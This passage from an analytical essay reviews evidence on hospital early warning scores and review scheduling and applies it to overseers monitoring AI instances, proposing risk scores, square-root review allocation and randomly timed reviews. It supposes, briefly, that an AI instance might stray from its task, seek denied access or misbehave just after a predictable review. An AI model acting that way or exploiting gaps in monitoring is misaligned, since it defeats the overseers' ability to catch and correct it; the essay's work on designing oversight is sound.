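Unexpected deaths halved under the new system, but most of that difference disappeared after adjustment. Hospitals in this design only switch from old to new, so patients under the new system were generally admitted later, and the adjustment removes improvements that would have happened anyway. The remaining difference is very uncertain, since the rates imply only about 75 unexpected deaths in the whole trial. Its interval runs from a fall of two thirds to almost a doubling.

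In his doctoral research, *The effect of a rapid response system on patient outcomes*, Haegdorens also tested how well NEWS predicted the same three events. He found that it performed acceptably but produced many false positives. Researchers in the same programme could not determine whether using the score saves lives.

Scott and colleagues suggest that hospitals may lose the benefit of early warning scores because staff often do not follow the rules for escalating care after a high score. In support, they note that mortality fell more in studies that introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with rules for calling a rapid response team, than in studies of the score alone. This explanation is plausible but poorly supported. Most of the studies in that comparison had no control group, and the Belgian trial tested a package and found no clear benefit. A trial comparing NEWS2 with no score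 is now unlikely in England because NHS England requires acute hospitals to use NEWS2.

### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN has the best result of any warning score tested in a large randomised trial. It estimates risk from when and how often nurses document their patients' condition, and does not depend on abnormal vital signs. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) gives examples of what raises the score, such as a nurse checking a ward patient's breathing every two hours, taking vital signs in the middle of the night, or holding back a scheduled medicine. Nurses tend to do these things when they are worried. The score appears as a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name in the electronic record. The icon is updated hourly, and doctors and nurses can see it without being interrupted by an alert.

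Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in two US health systems to show the CONCERN icon or not. Escalation rules stayed the same in both groups. The trial covered 60,893 admissions, and Nature Medicine published it in April 2025. NEJM Clinician reports death rates of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients.

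| First event during the stay | With the score (33,024 admissions) | Usual care (27,869 admissions) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so 0.64 means that patients in the CONCERN units died at about two thirds of the usual rate. The most likely explanation is that doctors learned sooner which patients worried the nurses. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, an earlier paper on the model, notes that nurses write their concerns in comments that colleagues rarely view. If this explanation is right, the score alerted doctors to what nurses already suspected, and patients reached intensive care while treatment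 could still help.

The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Twelve of the 37 usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the 37 units that showed the icon. Patients die more often in intensive care, so this imbalance inflates the gap between the raw death rates. The hazard ratio adjusts for intensive care, but the estimate of one death avoided for every 250 patients does not. Applying the hazard ratio to the usual-care death rate gives one death avoided for about every 300 patients.

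The way the researchers counted deaths is a bigger concern. The table counts only each patient's first event, so it leaves out any death that followed an unexpected transfer to intensive care. Because the score increased transfers, it may have shifted some deaths out of the count. This probably does not explain the whole result. The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected, so nearly all the extra transferred patients would have had to die to account for the difference. Comparing all hospital deaths, whatever happened first, would be more convincing.

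Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who received an order not to resuscitate before any of these events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders earlier, the study would have excluded more dying patients from the group with the score. A smaller inconsistency is that the paper reports an 11.2% shorter stay, but its adjusted ratio and its average stays both imply about 8.6%.

Both health systems are in northeastern U.S. cities, and charting habits differ between hospitals. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who did not work on the trial, points out that these habits differ even between nurses on the same unit. On a busy shift, a nurse may take vital signs on time but enter them much later. A hospital with different habits might have to retrain the model, and nobody knows whether the effect on deaths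 would be the same.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US electronic health records company, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled independent tests on more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. Results from individual hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

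The best-known of these tests was at the University of Michigan. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 67% of 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis and set off alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. On those figures, only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model can look accurate by following their decisions without giving useful warning. University of Michigan's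 *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. Its correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first orders for suspected sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still had the old version, and 95 had the new one.

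Hospitals also need to check the new model on their own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The AUCs are not strictly comparable across systems. The two systems with the highest AUCs had median stays of about five hours, and the other two about a day. Many patients who go home within hours are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, so part of the difference probably comes from the patients rather than the model. Wong and colleagues measured only prediction, so it is still unclear whether the new model prevents deaths.

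### What nurses notice that vital signs miss

Nurses can notice that a patient has turned pale or seems slightly less alert than yesterday before any measurement crosses a threshold. UK hospitals have begun to treat such impressions, including those of relatives, as a reason to act. Martha's Rule, named after a 13-year-old girl who died of sepsis after staff failed to act on her family's concerns, lets anyone alarmed about a patient request an urgent review.

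Sebat and colleagues measured how much such impressions can add, using the records of 4,581 patients whom a rapid response team had seen at one Californian hospital. They compared NEWS with eight signs a nurse can observe without equipment, including cold skin, laboured breathing, jaundice, and a fingertip that takes more than three seconds to regain its colour after being pressed. The eight signs predicted death within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.79, against 0.70 for NEWS. A simpler version used only confusion or reduced alertness, laboured breathing, cold skin and the fingertip test. Two of the 520 patients with none of these signs died within a day (0.4%), compared with 116 of the 857 patients with two or more (13.5%).

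The comparison gave the bedside signs an advantage over NEWS. The researchers chose and weighted the signs using the same patients they tested them on, whereas NEWS was fixed in advance. The hospital had also trained its nurses for years to look for such signs. And 93% of the patients had a NEWS of 5 or more, which limited how well the score could distinguish between them. Still, the study suggests that staff can tell very sick patients apart when nearly all of them score high.

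Combining vital signs with how often nurses record observations may predict deterioration better than using either alone. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used records of 63,285 intensive care patients to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. An older vital-signs score and a model based only on how often nurses recorded observations each had an AUC of 0.67. A model using both types of data had an AUC of 0.71 and a positive predictive value of 26%, compared with 12% for vital signs alone and 19% for nurses' recording alone. Some of the gain may have come from reweighting the vital signs, because the combined model could learn its own weights, while the older score's were fixed.

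### A risk score for an AI instance

Discrimination and calibration are arithmetic, so they can be calculated for AI instances without assuming anything about how those instances fail. Deciding what goes into the score is harder. NEWS2 can focus on likelihood because the outcomes it predicts are grave for any patient. The worst an AI instance could do ranges from spoiling a draft to deleting a company's customer records, so a score for AI has to estimate how much harm an instance could do as well as how likely it is to do it. No established score appears to do this, but the table sets out what one would need.

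| Part of the score | Component | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Permissions | What can the instance read, change, spend or send? |
| Fixed | Reversibility | Can staff undo its actions, and how quickly? |
| Fixed | People exposed | Who could be hurt, and how badly? |
| Changing | Recent behaviour | Has it strayed from its task, or tried to get access that it was denied? |
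| Changing | Monitor flags | What have automated monitors flagged, and how recently? |
| Changing | Overseers' unease | Has anyone who read its log felt that something was wrong? |

The fixed part comes from the instance's set-up and needs recalculating only when that changes, for example when someone grants it a new permission. It mainly describes the possible harm, and the changing part mainly describes the likelihood. NEWS2 adds its points, but multiplying makes more sense here because a sum would let a clean record offset dangerous permissions. Suppose one instance has a 5% chance of causing a $100 loss in the next hour, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected losses are $5 and $1,000, so the second instance deserves far more attention, although it is 50 times less likely to go wrong. This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, because even a correct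 ranking by likelihood alone would put the first instance on top.

The hospital evidence gives some reason to include overseers' unease in a risk score. The company could give overseers a button to record it, and could also copy CONCERN by noting when an overseer reopens a log or asks a colleague to look at it. Only extra attention that overseers chose to give should count, because the number of required reviews reflects the rules rather than anyone's worry. This assumes that overseers read enough of an instance's work to notice when something seems wrong. A nurse may spend a whole shift near a patient, but an overseer may see only a few minutes of a log, so overseers' unease could be mostly noise.

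The company would then have to test the score on its own instances, because a vendor's AUC may not hold for different tasks. The history of the Epic model suggests some precautions:

- The company should define an incident before it looks at the scores, and reviewers should search a random sample of unflagged logs as well as the flagged ones. Otherwise the score will seem to catch everything, because nobody looked for what it missed.
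- It should use only information from before a person recognised the problem. If an overseer's decision to pause an instance raises its score, the score will appear to predict incidents that the overseer had already found.
- It should report results separately for each type of task. A fleet full of trivial jobs would produce a flattering AUC, as short hospital visits probably did for the sepsis model.
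- It should repeat the test after any change to the AI model, its instructions or its tasks, since the incident rate may change too.

Such a test is imprecise when there are few incidents. If a company has found 20 incidents and measures an AUC of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.92, even if the test includes a very large number of harmless instances. The company could stage failures to get more cases, but these may be easier to detect than real ones.

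A score might pass all these tests and still prevent no harm, as happened with the alerts in Bailey and colleagues' trial. The company could test this with the same kind of randomised trial as for monitor flags, showing overseers the scores of only some instances.

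## Setting review frequency by risk

The intervals between checks in NEWS2 are based largely on expert opinion rather than data. Briggs and colleagues tried to derive better intervals from hospital records by estimating how likely a patient with each score is to come to serious harm before the next check.

### What patients risk between checks

To measure how long a check takes, the researchers watched staff take 715 sets of vital signs on 16 wards in four NHS hospitals. A set took about five minutes, including finding the equipment and walking to the patient, whether a registered nurse or an assistant took it. Checking five patients in one round took 12% less time per patient than checking one alone, and rounds of ten saved hardly any more.

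The main analysis used about 412,000 admissions and 9 million sets of observations from hospitals in Portsmouth and Oxford. For each NEWS value, the researchers built a survival model to estimate the chance that a patient would die, have a cardiac arrest or make an unplanned move to a high-care ward by any given time in the 24 hours after a check. The models ranked patients by risk well at both sites (AUCs of about 0.9 or higher) but overestimated the risk in Oxford, where fewer patients came to harm.

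The researchers then capped a patient's risk of an event before the next check, and calculated the longest gap between checks that kept the risk within the cap at each score. The table shows the gaps under the schedule that Portsmouth used from 2016 to 2019 and under three caps, with the estimated risk of an event during one gap in brackets.

| NEWS | Portsmouth schedule | Cap of 1.2% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 0.1% |
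|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 h (0.02%) | 24 h (0.07%) | 12 h (0.03%) | 12 h (0.03%) |
| 1 | 6 h (0.04%) | 24 h (0.15%) | 12 h (0.08%) | 12 h (0.08%) |
| 2 | 6 h (0.09%) | 24 h (0.37%) | 12 h (0.19%) | 6 h (0.09%) |
| 3 | 4 h (0.12%) | 24 h (0.90%) | 12 h (0.49%) | 2 h (0.05%) |
| 4 | 4 h (0.32%) | 14.1 h (1.20%) | 4 h (0.32%) | 1 h (0.07%) |
| 5 | 4 h (0.67%) | 6.4 h (1.20%) | 2 h (0.27%) | 15 min (0.00%) |
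| 6 | 2 h (0.43%) | 3.7 h (1.18%) | 2 h (0.43%) | 15 min (0.00%) |
| 7 | 1 h (0.44%) | 2.1 h (1.18%) | 1 h (0.44%) | 15 min (0.19%) |
| 8 | 1 h (0.89%) | 1.2 h (1.14%) | 15 min (0.20%) | 15 min (0.20%) |
| 9 | 30 min (0.67%) | 1.1 h (1.16%) | 15 min (0.35%) | 15 min (0.35%) |
| 10 | 30 min (1.19%) | 30 min (1.19%) | 15 min (0.38%) | 15 min (0.38%) |
| Change in staff time | – | −61% | −34% | +65% |

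The highest risk under the existing schedule was about 1.2%, at a score of 10. Allowing every patient that much risk would save 61% of the staff time spent on checks. The nurses and patients the researchers consulted would not accept 24-hour gaps between checks, and they pointed out that people on a ward don't think in ten-hour blocks. With a limit of 12 hours and gaps rounded down to familiar lengths, the saving falls to 39%.

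A cap of 0.5% more than halves the maximum risk and still saves 34% of staff time, because staff make far fewer checks on patients with scores of 0 to 3. A cap of 0.1%, roughly a tenth of the existing maximum, takes 65% more staff time. Even then, patients with scores of 7 to 10 run risks of 0.19% to 0.38%, because the shortest gap between checks in the model is 15 minutes, which stands for continuous monitoring. The schedule for scores of 8 to 10 is the same as under the 0.5% cap, and all the extra staff time goes to patients with scores of 2 to 7.

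The estimates for the highest scores are also unreliable. At a score of 9 with a 15-minute gap, the full report gives a 0.62% risk of death but a 0.35% risk of death, cardiac arrest or a move to high care. The second risk includes death, so it cannot be lower than the first.

### Who bears the added risk

About three-quarters of all checks find a score of 2 or less, so most patients would have longer gaps under the two schedules with fewer checks. The absolute risks for these patients are low, so Briggs and colleagues describe the difference in risk between 4 and 24 hours as small. But at a score of 2, going from 6 hours to 24 multiplies the risk in a single gap by about four. Under the 0.5% cap, the chance that a patient with a score of 0 gets noticeably worse before the next check (mostly a rise of 2 or more points) would also increase from 4% to 10%. The researchers warn that this schedule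 could increase the total risk across the hospital.

Three senior nurses and two patient representatives discussed an earlier version of this trade-off and found it acceptable, since most of the unnoticed rises in score would be from 0 or 1 to 2 or 3. One patient said of getting fewer checks than others, "this would worry me, but that's not a rational response". Patients also used checks to ask questions they would not have called a nurse for. The group suggested staff could briefly visit low-scoring patients without measuring anything.

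None of this shows what would happen to patients under a new schedule. The study was retrospective, and nobody has tested any of the three caps on patients. Staff checked the patients in the records about four times a day, so the 24-hour risk applies to patients who were still being checked during that time. A patient who went unchecked for 24 hours could do worse.

A longer gap between checks also carries more risk because it leaves more time for an event to occur. At a score of 0, the risk is 0.02% over 6 hours and 0.07% over 24 hours, so four 6-hour gaps carry about the same total risk (0.08%) as one 24-hour gap. The model takes the rate of events as given and cannot estimate how many an earlier check would have prevented. Petersen and colleagues' trial of 8-hour and 12-hour checks was too small to settle that.

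Briggs and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect a monitoring schedule to prevent more than 1% of hospital deaths. The 0.1% schedule would have to prevent 1.28% to be worth its cost at £20,000 per year of healthy life gained. Their firmest practical suggestion concerns patients with a score of 5, for whom a four-hour gap between checks carried more risk than the gaps used for scores of 4 or 6. Portsmouth had already moved patients with scores of 5 and 6 to hourly checks in 2019, as part of a new schedule that needed 14% more staff time.

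### How far wards depart from the schedule

These calculations assume that staff make every check on time. Hands, Reid and colleagues tested that assumption in *Patterns in the recording of vital signs and early warning scores* (2013), using a year of records from a hospital in Portsmouth, about 950,000 sets of observations. At the time, the hospital used ViEWS, a forerunner of NEWS. A handheld device calculated the score at the bedside and showed the nurse when the next check was due.

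Patients with a score of 9 or more were due a check every 30 minutes. Among those who had such a score between 8 pm and midnight, 31% had no further observations recorded before 6 am. For scores of 7 or 8, which required hourly checks, the figure was 47%. Staff did better by day, when 13% of the higher-scoring group and 19% of the lower-scoring group went without observations from noon to 6 pm.

| ViEWS score | Required gap | Mean gap, day | Mean gap, night |
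|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 6 or 12 h | 6.5 h | 9.0 h |
| 2 | 6 h | 6.1 h | 8.4 h |
| 3–6 | 4 h | 5.6 h | 7.9 h |
| 7–8 | 1 h | 4.9 h | 6.6 h |
| 9 or more | 30 min | 4.2 h | 5.2 h |

The sickest patients were scheduled for at least 12 times as many checks as the healthiest. In practice, the average time between checks differed by a factor of less than two. Staff recorded more than a fifth of all observations in two hours of the day, 6 to 7 am and 9 to 10 pm, near the end and the start of the night shift. They were evidently doing rounds of the whole ward. Hands and colleagues suggest that washing, meals, ward rounds and sleep made it hard to follow individual timetables.

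The averages make the problem look worse than it was. They include only gaps that spanned noon or midnight, and longer gaps are more likely to span those times. Staff may also have failed to enter some readings from patients on continuous monitors. In Briggs and colleagues' later data from the same hospital, four in five checks after a score of 9 or more came within 90 minutes. By then the hospital had made an effort to reduce late checks.

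Overseers of AI instances do not have to walk between beds, and software can put the most overdue review at the top of their list. But they will also have other work, and if they respond to it as nurses do, they will review risky instances late. A schedule that calls for reviewing riskier instances much more often may therefore produce nearly uniform review in practice. To check for this, a company should measure the actual time between reviews in each risk tier, a group of instances that get the same level of attention because their estimated risk is similar.

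### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

Capping the risk a patient can accumulate between checks shortens the time between them in proportion to the patient's risk, so a patient at ten times the risk gets about ten times as many checks. Briggs and colleagues argue that this makes care more equitable. They acknowledge that it does not minimise total risk across the hospital and leave that problem to future research, though a simple model gives an answer.

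Suppose an AI instance fails f times a day on average, at unpredictable moments, and each failure does harm at a rate of h per day until an overseer notices it. The overseer reviews the instance r times a day at even intervals and always recognises a failure. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so it lasts half the gap on average, or 1/(2r) days. The expected harm per day is then w/(2r), where w is f times h.

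Adding one review a day reduces this harm by roughly w/(2r²). If that reduction were larger for one instance than for another, the company could lower total harm by moving some reviews from the second to the first. At the best allocation, w/r² is therefore the same for every instance, so r is proportional to the square root of w. An instance with 100 times the risk of another gets 10 times as many reviews.

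In a hypothetical fleet, 90 low-risk instances have w = 1, 10 high-risk instances have w = 100, and the overseers can do 190 reviews a day.

| Rule | Daily reviews per low-risk instance | Daily reviews per high-risk instance | Harm from the 90 | Harm from the 10 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.9 | 1.9 | 24 | 263 | 287 |
| Proportional to w | 0.17 | 17.4 | 258 | 29 | 287 |
| Square root of w | 1 | 10 | 45 | 50 | 95 |

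Proportional review does no better overall than ignoring risk. It nearly eliminates the harm from the 10 dangerous instances, but it leaves each of the other 90 unreviewed for almost six days at a time. With N instances and R reviews a day, both rules always give a total harm of N times the sum of the w values, divided by 2R. In this example, the square-root rule cuts that total by two thirds with the same number of reviews.

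Researchers have found the same rule in different problems. In *Replication Strategies in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Cohen and Shenker (2002) studied how many copies of each file a network should hold so that random searches find files quickly. Copying all files equally and copying them in proportion to demand gave the same average search time. Every allocation between those two was faster, and copying files in proportion to the square root of demand was fastest.

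Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* shows that randomly screening travellers in proportion to their estimated risk finds a wrongdoer no faster than ignoring the estimates, because screeners keep stopping the same innocent people. For cancer screening, *Surveillance Schedules for Medical Examinations* also derives a square-root rule from the incidence of the disease at each age. Its abstract applies the rule to the interval between examinations, but it must mean their frequency, because otherwise the people at highest risk would be examined least often.

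Applying the rule to Briggs and colleagues' figures gives a schedule that checks patients with a score of 5 between seven and eight times as often as those with a score of 0. The ratio was only 1.5 under the old Portsmouth schedule and is 12 under the NEWS2 chart. The comparison is rough because it assumes that an hour's delay does equal harm at both scores and that a check would catch every event.

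The square-root rule is less fair to individuals than proportional review. In the example, each instance causes an expected harm of 2.9 under proportional review, while under the square-root rule each low-risk instance causes 0.5 and each high-risk one causes 5. This inequality is a serious objection on a ward, where each patient bears the risk of their own missed deterioration. An AI instance bears no such risk, so a company has less reason to equalise harm across instances. But if each instance serves different customers, customers of the high-risk instances bear ten times the harm of the others, and the company may owe them more reviews than the rule provides.

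A company that can pay for more reviews can also choose the total number. If each review costs c, the sum of harm and review costs is lowest when r, the number of reviews per day, is the square root of w/(2c). Suppose an instance fails once in 100 days, and an unnoticed failure costs $10,000 a day. Then w, the failure rate times the daily cost of a failure, is 100, and at $5 a review the company should review the instance about three times a day.

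The rule holds only if harm builds up steadily until someone steps in. If the harm from a failure grows with the square of the delay, the best frequency is proportional to the cube root of risk, which spreads reviews still more evenly. The rule does not help with harm done within seconds, which a company has to prevent by blocking actions or requiring approval.

### Reviews that miss failures

Overseers will not recognise every failure they look at. Let s be the probability that a review detects a failure under way, and let T be the time between reviews. On average, the first review comes T/2 after a failure starts. If reviews are independent and equally likely to detect the failure, detection takes 1/s reviews on average, which adds 1/s − 1 intervals after the first review. The mean delay from failure to detection is therefore T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2).

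With perfect reviews, the average delay is half the gap between reviews. It rises to three-quarters of the gap at 80% sensitivity and to one and a half gaps at 50%, three times as long as with perfect reviews.

A company can use the formula to choose between careful and quick reviews. Suppose an overseer can either spend ten minutes on an instance every hour and catch 80% of failures, or spend five minutes every half hour. The careful reviews give a mean delay of 45 minutes. The quick ones match that if they catch 50% of failures, and do worse if they catch fewer.

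Low sensitivity also affects how the company should divide its reviews, because the best frequency is now proportional to the square root of w(1/s − 1/2). Instances whose failures are harder to see should get more reviews than equally risky ones whose failures are obvious. Press reaches a similar conclusion about screening and admits it may seem counterintuitive, because it means looking more often where each look is less likely to succeed.

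Independence between reviews is a strong assumption here. A sensitivity of 50% might mean that each review has an even chance of catching any failure, or that half of all failures are obvious and the other half never show in the log, so repeat reviews would never find them. A nurse who misses a fast pulse at noon may well catch it at four, but two overseers who read the same misleading summary will probably both miss the problem. Having a different person review the full log, or checking the files that the instance changed, should make reviewers less likely to miss the same failures.

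### Wrong risk ratings and random review

The square-root rule needs an estimate of each instance's risk. *Face Value*, a Scientific American article on Press's work, calls accurate risk estimates for travellers "a tall order". A company with few recorded incidents will find it hard to do better for AI instances.

The square-root rule reduces the effect of rating errors compared with proportional review. If a company underestimates an instance's risk by a factor of 100, the instance gets a tenth of the reviews it should have under the square-root rule, and a hundredth under proportional review. Suppose one of the 90 low-risk instances in the example actually has w = 100. Under the square-root rule, it causes an expected harm of 50 instead of the 5 it would cause if correctly rated. Under proportional review it causes 287, as much as the company expected from its entire fleet. Under uniform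 review it causes only 26, because review frequency does not depend on the ratings.

If the company knew nothing about where the risk was, uniform review would be the safest choice. The worst case is a dangerous instance in the least reviewed part of the fleet, and uniform review covers every part equally. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case is called minimax reasoning. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* uses it to schedule checks when the probability of failure is unknown.

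Most companies will have ratings that are informative but sometimes badly wrong. They can allocate most reviews by the square-root rule and use the rest to review instances chosen at random from every tier, regardless of rating. These random reviews put a floor under how often each instance is reviewed on average. In the example, spreading 19 of the 190 reviews evenly across all 100 instances raises total expected harm only from 95 to about 96, if the timing of reviews stays even. The floor matters most for instances with extremely low ratings. An instance with w = 0.0001 would be reviewed once every 100 days under the square-root rule alone, but about once every five days with the floor.

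Random reviews also provide the unflagged cases a company needs to test its ratings. If 300 random reviews in the lowest tier find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such reviews would find one. If a review catches only half of the failures under way, the true share of failing instances could be as high as 2%. The company has to keep these results separate from those of reviews prompted by a flag, which can't be used to estimate how often the average instance fails.

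The timing of reviews should be unpredictable as well. A patient's deterioration doesn't depend on when the nurse will check, but an AI instance that could predict its reviews might misbehave just after one. Compared with the same number of evenly spaced reviews, completely random timing doubles the mean delay before the next review, from half an average gap to a whole one. Doing one review at a random moment within each scheduled period lengthens the mean delay by only a sixth, but an instance reviewed early in one period could still be sure of no further review until the next. A company can remove that certainty by adding a few reviews at completely random times.

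## Choosing escalation thresholds

Each organisation must decide how strong a warning has to be before staff escalate a case. Staff miss problems if the threshold is too high, and senior people spend time on cases that don't need them if it is too low. Researchers have measured both effects for NEWS and NEWS2.

### Why most alarms about rare problems are false

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that have a problem. The formula is:

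positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all cases that raise a correct alarm, and the bottom line is the share that raise any alarm.

Suppose one AI session in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of a million sessions, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 sessions. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about one in 112, are real.

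Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every bad session would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make one alarm in 12 real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

It also matters whether a monitor checks each action or a whole session. If a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate checks every action separately, a harmless session of 200 actions has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) points out that the same rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, and therefore recommends that companies convert a monitor's error rates into an expected number of cases for people to review before choosing a threshold.

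### How many extra alarms it takes to find one more patient

Under the 2012 version of NEWS, staff had to call a doctor for a total score of 5 or more, or for any single measurement that scored 3. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) tested the second trigger on about 943,000 sets of observations from Portsmouth. They counted the deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care that followed an alert within 24 hours.

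Adding the single-measurement trigger would have raised the number of calls from 220 to 307 a day, or by 40%. The number of events detected would have risen from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or by 3%. That is nearly 1,000 extra calls for each extra event. With the total alone, there were about 74 calls per event. (The paper's daily averages assume 488 days, but its dates cover only about 400, so the percentages are safer than the daily figures.)

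Some of the extra calls were for patients who went on to deteriorate. The odds of an event with a total of 3 from a single measurement were about a quarter of the odds with a total of 5. With a total of 4 that included a 3, they were about half. But many of the patients who deteriorated also reached a total of 5 at another check that day, so the extra call did not identify anyone new. It may have come earlier, which could have helped the patient, but the researchers' count does not include that benefit. Nurses may also have already been acting on single extreme readings, which would make those readings look less dangerous than they are.

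Jarvis and colleagues suggested that staff could keep checking such patients every hour without calling a doctor for that reason alone. The College's 2017 revision made a smaller change, reducing the urgency of the response to a single 3.

*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) examined about 100,000 admissions to a large Birmingham hospital. The researchers took each patient's first score in every 24-hour period and checked whether the patient died or went to intensive care in the next 24 hours. This happened after only 580 of 258,678 scores (0.22%). The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the added burden of lowering the threshold by one point.

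| NEWS2 threshold | Scores flagged | Events detected | Reviews per event | Extra reviews per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 3,824 | 153 | 25 | – |
| 6 or more | 7,252 | 216 | 34 | 54 |
| 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | 52 | 126 |
| 4 or more | 26,484 | 318 | 84 | 254 |
| 3 or more | 53,713 | 383 | 141 | 419 |

At a threshold of 5, the score detected 46% of events, and 1.9% of its alerts were followed by an event. Adding the single-measurement trigger produced 8,040 more alerts and detected 20 more events, or about 400 extra reviews per additional event. Lowering the threshold to 4 would require about 250 extra reviews per additional event, so it looks like the better way to detect more events, although 20 events are too few for a precise comparison.

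These results are much worse than those from Nottingham, where a threshold of 5 had a sensitivity of 87%. One reason is that Pankhurst and colleagues left out scores taken while a patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. Patients with these orders accounted for 88% of deaths outside intensive care, and a response team can rarely change their outcome. Another reason is that staff measure very sick patients many times a day, so counting every reading gives extra weight to patients already known to be ill. Counting every reading raised the AUC in Birmingham from 0.78 to 0.85.

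Staff in Birmingham recorded an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day. At that rate, a threshold of 5 would produce about 38 alerts a day for every 100 patients. If each alert took a clinician an hour, answering them all would require 7.8 full-time clinicians. Limiting responses to one per patient per day would reduce this to 2.6, or to 0.9 at a threshold of 7. The one-hour figure is an assumption based on a single study of a Dutch response team.

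### The case for simple, low triggers

*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) argues for much lower triggers. At the researchers' federal hospital in North Chicago, nurses call the intensive care unit as soon as a patient has any one of 14 signs, rather than adding up points. The signs include laboured breathing, a change in mental state and a general "condition of concern". An intensive care nurse and doctor arrive within ten minutes. The paper argues that a points total misses signs that nurses can see and delays the call because staff have to record the readings first.

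Over almost 14 months, 67% of the 182 calls led to a transfer to a higher level of care. The researchers calculated that 87% of the patients would have had a NEWS of only 4 or less. The hospital had three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions, or 0.8 per 1,000, compared with 1.4 to 11.8 per 1,000 at 101 US veterans' hospitals.

The NEWS totals are low largely because the researchers gave points only for the signs that had prompted the call. A patient whose nurse called about fast breathing could get at most 3 points, however abnormal the patient's pulse and blood pressure were. The researchers gave no points for a "condition of concern".

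The study also covers only patients for whom a nurse called, so it can't show how many others had one of the signs or deteriorated without a call. The transfers are weak evidence that the calls were necessary, since nearly half were of patients, mostly from the hospital's nursing home, sent to the emergency department for evaluation. Based on three cardiac arrests, the 95% confidence interval for the arrest rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000, which overlaps with the rates at the better veterans' hospitals.

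The North Chicago hospital had about one call for every 20 admissions, whereas in Portsmouth the readings that reached a total of 5 would have produced about two per admission. Nurses in North Chicago probably used their judgement about which signs deserved a call, and a hospital with so few calls can answer all of them quickly. The study is therefore better evidence for trusting nurses' judgement than for lowering a threshold that a computer applies.

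Escalating on a single trigger may suit AI instances better than patients. Total scores work well on a ward because a deteriorating patient usually has several abnormal measurements at once. An AI instance can delete a database with one command while the rest of its log looks normal, so a company may want to escalate some actions regardless of the instance's total score.

### Weighing a review against its cost

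Staff should escalate a case when p × B > C, where p is the probability of a problem, B is the harm a review would avert, and C is the burden of the review. The threshold probability is therefore C/B. B is smaller than the full harm the problem could cause, because a reviewer may miss the problem or arrive too late. C includes the attention the review takes from other cases.

Suppose a bad session would cost a company $10,000 and a review prevents the damage half the time, so B is $5,000. A review takes five minutes of an overseer's time, which costs $10. The threshold is $10 divided by $5,000, which is 0.2%, or one in 500. An alarm is therefore well worth answering even if only one in 112 such alarms is real.

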